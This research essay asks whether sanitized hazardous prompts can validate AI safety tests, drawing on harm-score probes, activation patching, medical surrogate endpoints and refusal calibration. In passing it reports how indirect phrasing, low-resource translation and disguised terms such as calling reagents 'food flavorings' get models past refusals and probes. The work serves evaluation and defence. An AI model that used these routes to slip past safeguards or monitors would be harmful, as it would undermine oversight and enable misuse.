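Here *f* lists how active each category is, and *s* describes the model's visible response, for example as a refusal or a hedge. The matrix *T* converts *s* into the pattern of internal activity expected with that response. *D* is 0 when the actual pattern points the same way as the expected one, and 1 when the two are at right angles.

In a follow-up with 100 explicit prompts per risk level, Gemma 2 2B answered 84 of the benign biology prompts, and features labelled "refusal" were active during 82 of those answers. They were also active during all 76 answers at the middle risk level and all 33 at the highest. Because these features are active nearly every time the model answers, they carry hardly any information about danger. DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology instead of hazard, but they may be even less specific. DeLeeuw selected them by a statistical contrast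 and found on inspection that many responded to generic technical vocabulary.

A more basic weakness of the divergence score is that its sign depends on the prompts used to fit *T*. DeLeeuw first fitted *T* on the 75 evaluation prompts, and hazardous prompts scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than benign ones. With *T* fitted on separate prompts that had a different framing, hazardous prompts scored 0.97 standard deviations lower. The score therefore cannot support a comparison between real and sanitized prompts, which nearly always differ in framing.

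*D* separated answers from refusals much better on Gemma 4, but the gap probably comes from the visible response, which is part of the formula, and not from the activations. Answers had an average *D* of 0.896 and refusals 0.249, with no overlap. The scores within each group barely varied, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004, probably because *f* was almost the same for every prompt and *D* took one value when *s* indicated an answer and another when it indicated a refusal.

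The study's most useful result for sanitized testing is that Gemma 2 behaved differently on vague and explicit hazardous prompts. DeLeeuw's original 22 hazardous prompts named a category, such as aerosol dispersion, without making an explicit request, and Gemma 2 hedged on all of them. It hedged on none of the 100 explicit prompts, refusing 67 and answering 33. Testing with only the vaguer prompts would have missed those 33 answers. The two sets were not matched item by item, so the difference may not come from explicitness alone.

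### Copying the harm signal from a real prompt

None of these studies compares a real hazardous prompt with its own sanitized version. An interchange test could do so directly, by copying the harm component from the real prompt's run into the sanitized prompt's run and checking whether refusal changes. Nobody appears to have published one. It would need four steps:

1. Run the real prompt through the model once and save its activations, without generating an answer.
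2. Run the sanitized prompt and record its harm score and its preference for refusing, *L*.
3. Run the sanitized prompt again, but replace its harm component with the real prompt's at a layer and token chosen in advance.
4. Measure *L* again, then let the model answer and see whether it refuses.

With a single harmfulness direction, the replacement is simple to write down:

*h_patched = h_sanitized + d · w*

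In an invented example, the real prompt has a harm score of 10 and the sanitized one 8.5, so the paired gap *d* is 1.5. The preference for refusing, *L*, is 4 for the real prompt and 1 for the sanitized one. Copying the real prompt's harm score into the sanitized run raises that run's score by *d*. If *L* then rises to 2, the copy restores (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or a third, of the lost preference for refusing. The weaker harm signal would explain that third, and something else about the edit would explain the rest.

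If the two prompts have equal harm scores, *d* in the formula is zero and copying the harm component changes nothing, so the test is uninformative for the pairs an evaluator hopes to find. For those pairs, she can instead copy everything except the harm component. If *L* changes, the prompts differ in something that affects refusal but that the harm score does not measure, perhaps the fictional setting or the removal of a notorious name.

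She also needs to know whether the harm score influences refusal on prompts like these. She can test this by copying the harm component from the real pathogen question into its harmless twin, the question about baker's yeast. If the model becomes more likely to refuse the yeast question, the harm direction has some influence on refusal. If refusal doesn't change even at the real prompt's full harm score, matching scores on real and sanitized prompts would be weak grounds for predicting behaviour. Repeating the test with smaller amounts of the harm component would show how large a difference in score it takes to change refusal, which she could use as the margin for an equivalence test.

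A null result would be hard to interpret without further checks. If the evaluator copies at the end of the instruction, the template tokens after it can still draw on every earlier word of the sanitized prompt, so the copied signal may have to compete with the original one. The model may also have settled on its answer before the chosen layer, as Llama seems to. The evaluator should therefore test several layers and also copy at the end of the prompt. A random direction of the same length can serve as a control. It is also worth copying from the sanitized prompt into the real one, because Chu and colleagues found that the two directions of a swap can differ by a factor of two or more.

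The model writes text only in response to the sanitized prompt. Copying everything except the harm component needs more care because it could carry the real organism's identity into the answer. In that case, and when copying into the real prompt, the evaluator can stop at *L* without generating text.

For a reasoning model, *L* alone would not be enough. She would have to let the model reason after the copy and see whether it still reached the same decision.

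Enough prompts should be available. Reblitz-Richardson's estimate of 140 pairs was for a different comparison, but it indicates the rough scale, and BioTIER alone contains more hazardous prompts than that. A team that already has those prompts would have to write a sanitized version and a harmless twin of each, then run all three on a model whose weights it can access. The model would also have to refuse some of the real prompts and answer others.

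## Whether internal similarity can validate a sanitized test

Suppose the evaluator finds that her question about an invented organism has almost the same harm score as the real pathogen question. She would like to conclude that the model will respond to both in the same way. That conclusion needs four premises, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. The harm score measures harm. She needs a direction fitted on matched pairs, and harmless twins for both versions of the prompt.
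2. The two versions have nearly the same harm score. She needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and a look at the individual pairs.
3. The model's response depends on the harm score. She needs an intervention, such as the interchange test, because a correlation could come from wording that affects both.
4. Nothing else that affects the response differs between the two versions. No single experiment can show this. She can only list likely differences, such as a fictional setting or a missing notorious name, and test them one at a time.

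Internal similarity is evidence for only one of these premises, that the two versions score alike. If she were 90% sure of each premise and the premises were independent, she could be only about 66% sure that all four held. Collecting more pairs would make her more confident that the scores match, but would add little evidence for the other three premises.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a surrogate endpoint because it substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", in the definition used in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues,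 2024).

A surrogate can predict the true outcome well and still mislead. Patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats. The CAST trial then gave 755 heart attack survivors one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial stopped early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm.

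In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for ruling out such failures. The surrogate must predict the true endpoint, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the true endpoint. The strictest criterion, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out formally, is that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's influence on the true endpoint. In the evaluator's case, sanitizing takes the place of the treatment, the harm score is the surrogate and refusal is the true endpoint. The strict criterion then becomes

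*P(refusal | harm score, version) = P(refusal | harm score)*

where *version* is either real or sanitized. If two prompts have the same harm score, knowing which one is sanitized should not help anyone predict whether the model will refuse it. This turns the premise that nothing else differs into something an evaluator can check with data, at least on prompts that she can run.

Later statisticians found the criteria hard to use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the strict criterion "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", because few surrogates capture the whole effect of a treatment. Data can also satisfy it without any causal link. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the underlying model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. An alarming word in a prompt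 could be such a cause if it raised the harm score and separately triggered a refusal. Manyara and colleagues conclude that the criteria remain important as concepts but have limited practical use.

Many researchers now test surrogates at two levels, in individual patients and across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours disappeared had less than half the risk of a later relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so tumour disappearance worked well as a surrogate for individual patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (an R² of 0.03). For a different surrogate and a different kind of treatment, the R² was 0.85.

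Most evidence on harm scores is about individual prompts. It shows, for example, whether a model tends to refuse higher-scoring prompts. To validate a sanitized test, an evaluator needs to know whether an edit that lowers the harm score by a certain amount also lowers refusal by a predictable amount. Testing this requires several kinds of edit, just as Buyse and colleagues needed several trials, because a thousand prompts all sanitized by inventing an organism would be equivalent to one large trial.

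A validation can also stop holding when conditions change. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progressed was an excellent surrogate for survival when patients had few treatment options after progression, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available, the R² was 0.46. Similarly, a validation that was sound for one version of a model may no longer hold after the developer changes its refusal training.

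### The proposal to validate proxy tasks

Developers often use proxies without this kind of validation and state the proxies' limits instead. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the chemistry questions in WMDP to assess chemical weapons risk, but notes that they do not test whether the model would give hazardous help in conversation.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing how well proxy tasks predict uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and rate how similar the tasks in each pair are. They would extend a proxy's result to a target they cannot test only if the proxy had predicted uplift on other tasks within a set range of similarity.

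The main text suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction. The appendix instead recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is much weaker because R² is the square of the correlation, so the minimum R² would be only about 0.06. Both thresholds are low by medical standards. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* normally accepts a surrogate at an R² of 0.6 across trials. According to *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a correlation high only if its whole confidence interval is above 0.85, which corresponds to an R² of 0.72.

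The last column below shows how much each threshold would shrink the typical prediction error, compared with always guessing the average.

| Threshold | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, appendix | 0.06 | 3% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, main text | 0.25 | 13% |
| Review of cancer trials | 0.60 | 37% |
| IQWiG, high correlation | 0.72 | 47% |

An R² threshold of 0.25 may be reasonable for discarding useless proxies in a young field with small, noisy studies, but it would be a poor basis for telling a developer that a model is safe to release.

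The appendix also models the chance that a proxy is valid as a function of its similarity to the target, *S*:

*P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 S))*

At the similarity of 0.78 in the worked example, this gives the 88% chance mentioned earlier. But it also gives a 68% chance at a similarity of zero, and only 91% at a similarity of one. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so these figures don't count against the method, but a high predicted validity means little until someone has estimated the constants from real pairs of tasks.

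An evaluator could adapt the proposal by measuring refusal instead of uplift and using the gap in harm scores instead of the experts' similarity ratings. The ratings would still be worth keeping, because they describe how dangerous the task actually is, and a model may represent that danger wrongly.

### How much a match or a mismatch should count

A large gap in harm scores seems to be stronger evidence against a sanitized test than a close match is for it. If the model's response depends on how harmful it represents a request to be, it should respond differently to a sanitized prompt that has lost most of the original's harm score. A close match removes that objection, but the prompts may still differ in other ways that affect the response.

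The closest evidence comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), which used 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each request, which differed only in how openly they stated the same aim. Gemma 4 31B had eight attempts at each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

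The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two graders both found at least one harmful answer, judging by what the original request had asked for.

For the 284 requests that the model refused in direct form but answered in indirect form, the harm score dropped by 2.4 times the standard deviation of scores on ordinary prompts. An evaluator who saw such a drop and rejected the indirect version as a substitute would have been right in all 284 cases.

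However, Karne selected those cases because the response changed from a refusal to an answer. A drop in score is useful as a warning only if it is less common among pairs that get the same response. Among the requests that Gemma refused, indirect ones scored an average of 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and blunt ones 4.9. The two groups contain different requests, so the difference of 1.8 is not the drop for any particular request. But it suggests that many requests lost a good part of their score and were still refused, probably because both versions stayed above the level at which the model starts to refuse.

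A gap can also come from wording. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens prompts, by computing the average change in activations from indirect to blunt requests and adding it to the activations for indirect ones. Among requests that Gemma answered, the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, though the text was unchanged. Using the same change computed from harmless requests raised the share nearly as much. A sanitized prompt may therefore register as less harmful partly because it is less blunt, and testing harmless twins of the prompts would help to reveal this.

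Translated prompts can match the originals internally and still produce different behavior. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in languages with a lot of text online, but only 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction fitted on the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. Someone who checked only whether this direction transferred would have accepted the translations as substitutes for the English prompts.

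Comparing the scores themselves would have caught part of the problem, because harmful requests scored lower in the languages with little text. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction back, the models refused many more of these requests but still answered some, so a low harm score cannot explain every failure. The direction may also be partly a refusal direction, since the team read it at the final token and chose the layer where removing it reduced refusal most.

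Invented figures can show how much the supposed asymmetry depends on the misleading mismatches. Suppose half of all sanitized prompts are good substitutes, and 40% of the bad substitutes still match their originals in harm score. The table gives the probability that a prompt is a good substitute, given whether its score matches the original's.

| Good substitutes that match | Chance after a match | Chance after a mismatch |
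|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |

In the top row, a mismatch is a good reason to reject a prompt, but a match is only weak evidence in its favour. In the bottom row, many substitutes are good despite a mismatch, because both versions score high enough for the model to refuse them. A mismatch there is therefore little more informative than a match. The evaluator should treat a gap as serious when it is much larger than the gap between the two harmless twins and spans the range of scores where the model's responses change. She has to observe the model's behaviour to find that range.

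### Calibrating the gap on milder prompts

She can observe behaviour safely on requests that are harmful but not very dangerous. If she learns how gaps in harm score relate to gaps in refusal on those, she can apply the relationship to prompts that she does not want the model to answer. The calibration would take five steps:

1. Collect harmful requests at several levels of hazard. Write several sanitized versions of each, using different kinds of edit, and a harmless twin for every version.
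2. At the lower levels, let the model answer both the original and the sanitized versions many times. Record how often it refuses each.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the refusal gap from the gap in harm scores, after correcting both scores with the twins.
4. Leave out the highest level that she can run safely and check whether the formula predicts it.
5. Pass each real hazardous prompt through the model once, without generating an answer. Use its harm score to predict how often the model would refuse it.

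*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) shows one way to grade prompts by harm. Its 300 requests cover ten topics at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to requests from AdvBench. Each request has two paraphrases, which could help set the margin for an equivalence test. Even the requests at the top level are far less dangerous than a specialist's request about a pathogen, so a biology team would have to add its own levels.

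Refusal alone is not enough as an outcome, because a model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared harmful prompts in English and Somali. The model Aya 23 8B refused 83% of them in English and 5% in Somali, but the share it complied with also fell, from 17% to 4%, because most of its Somali output was neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. The evaluator should fit harmful answers separately from refusals, particularly if an odd invented term might confuse the model.

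The table shows the calibration with invented numbers. Harm-score gaps are in points on the earlier scale, and refusal gaps are in percentage points.

| Hazard level | Gap in harm score | Originals refused | Sanitized versions refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 40% | 26% | 14 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| 5 (real hazardous prompts) | 2.5 | Not run | 64% | 32 (predicted) |

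The results for levels 1 to 3 fit the line

*refusal gap = 2 + 12 × gap in harm score*

which also predicts the 26-point gap at level 4 correctly. Real data would be much messier. At level 5 the line predicts a refusal gap of 32 points, so the model should refuse about 96% of the real prompts. If predictions for individual prompts at level 4 were typically wrong by 10 points, she should expect errors at least that large at level 5.

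A sanitized test can therefore be useful even if its harm scores differ from those of the original prompts, as long as the difference is predictable. The evaluator can then correct for it, as she would with a scale that always reads two kilograms too low.

The two numbers in the formula also bear on separate premises. The 12 measures how strongly refusal follows the harm score across edits. The 2 is the refusal gap that would remain if the scores matched exactly, so it estimates the effect of everything else that sanitizing changes. If the 2 were 25, the model would refuse real prompts far more often than sanitized ones with the same scores, and matching scores would be a poor reason to trust the test.

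In this table the gap in harm score rises with the hazard level, so either could cause the growing refusal gap. To separate their effects, each request needs several sanitized versions that lower the score by different amounts at the same hazard level. The formula can be useful for prediction even if the harm score does not cause refusal, as Buyse and colleagues point out for medical surrogates. But a relationship without a causal basis is more likely to fail outside the range in which she measured it, and level 5 is outside that range.

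### Where the extrapolation could fail

A straight line eventually predicts impossible results. If the model had refused 75% of the sanitized prompts at level 5, the same calculation would predict that it refuses 107% of the real ones. A curve that levels off near 100% avoids this, but she then has to guess where it levels off.

The same gap can also have different effects depending on the original prompt's score. Suppose a model refuses every request with a harm score above 7. At level 3, it would refuse an original that scores 7.5 but answer a sanitized version that scores 6. At level 5, it would refuse both an original that scores 10 and a sanitized version that scores 8.5, even though the gap is still 1.5 points. The formula should therefore include the original's score as well as the gap. Karne's results make this pattern plausible, since the refused requests covered a wide range of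 high scores.

A more serious risk is that something affects the model's response only at the top level. For example, a developer may have trained the model to refuse questions about particular pathogens, regardless of the questions' harm scores. If no lower-level request names such a pathogen, results at those levels would not reveal this, and the remaining gap of 2 points could jump to 30. The evaluator can check for this by asking harmless questions that name the pathogen, such as when scientists first identified it. If the model often refuses them, the name itself is affecting its responses.

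The probe may also work poorly on the most dangerous prompts, because specialists may write them in longer and more technical language. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even when the kind of misuse was the same. Padding the sanitized prompts to the length of the dangerous ones would be a simple precaution.

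A model that seldom refuses even the most severe requests, like Olmo 3 7B in Reblitz-Richardson's study, would give her almost nothing to fit.

Leaving out one hazard level and predicting it from the others is the best available check. Wu and Wei used the same approach for probe error, fitting their scaling laws on smaller models and predicting the next size up. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the true error 72% of the time, compared with 54% for a straight line drawn through the two largest models. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three model sizes, and 10 of 12 when it used six. An evaluator would therefore do better with six hazard levels than with three. But Wu and Wei could eventually measure the larger models, whereas the evaluator can't check her final prediction because she has decided not to observe the behaviour it describes.

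### Reading a prompt without an answer

The single pass that gives the harm score also gives the probability of every first token, which can reveal a refusal directly. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the word "I", which opens most of its refusals, an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. The most likely first word on harmless requests averaged 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a general version, introduced by Arditi and colleagues, that adds up the probabilities of a list of words that usually begin refusals.

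This is a strong objection to the whole protocol. If the evaluator can run the real prompt once, she could skip the harm score and check whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues found that, for a model that answers immediately, the first word tracks refusal much more closely than the harm score does. She should therefore use the first word at least to check the calibrated prediction.

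Calibration has advantages over relying on the first token. The sanitized test produces full answers, which graders can examine for partial help, and people without access to the real prompts could use a calibrated version. Calibration can also work for reasoning models, whose first token begins a chain of thought. Because the formula is fitted to the model's final behavior at the lower levels, it accounts for how reasoning usually changes the outcome, but it would miss an argument that the model makes only about the most dangerous requests.

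Refusal may also develop gradually in models that do not reason before answering. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), adding the harm direction once at layer 10 made refusal words more likely for only about two layers, and the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it again at every step of the answer recovered about 65% of the lost refusal. A single pass over the prompt cannot capture such a process, which is another reason to fit the formula to complete answers.

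### Who could do this

A team that already holds restricted prompts could start with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. The BioTIER prompts from Marshall and colleagues vary in directness, framing and detail. gpt-oss-120b refused just under half of the hazardous ones, so the team would have plenty of both refusals and answers to compare. The result would apply only to that model.

Developers of the strictest models are better placed to make this comparison, because some already run harm probes on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processes each exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic ending 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic also had about 7,000 exchanges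 in which hired testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore had a probe, the model's activations and genuinely hazardous prompts, and lacked only matched sanitized versions of those prompts.

However, a production probe can't simply be reused as a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on labels for whole exchanges, so its score for a prompt alone may be less reliable. They also wanted it to catch disguised requests, because attackers had told models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". An evaluator who replaces a real substance with an invented one does something similar. A probe that detects such disguises should give the sanitized and dangerous prompts similar scores, even if the model is more willing to answer one of them. Similar scores would therefore be good evidence of how the safeguard will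 respond but weak evidence of how the model will.

Two other production systems fit parts of the protocol. The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini read only the user's input, so they don't need the model's answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for the Beam model trained on conversations divided into short labelled pieces, so it can score a harmful request separately from a harmless reply. It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces when set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations. Both studies concern cyber attacks, so a team studying pathogens would need new training data.

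Outsiders cannot repeat any of this on a closed model, so the developer would be validating its own tests. One remedy is for the developer to commit to its margin, formula and held-out level before it looks at the real prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government bodies like AISI run secure registries for such plans and results. The developer could then publish the gaps and prediction errors without releasing any hazardous prompts.

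Illegal prompts are harder still, because a tester without legal authorisation is not allowed to possess them or run them through a model. She could calibrate on lawful requests, but she would have no harm score for the real prompt to put into the formula.
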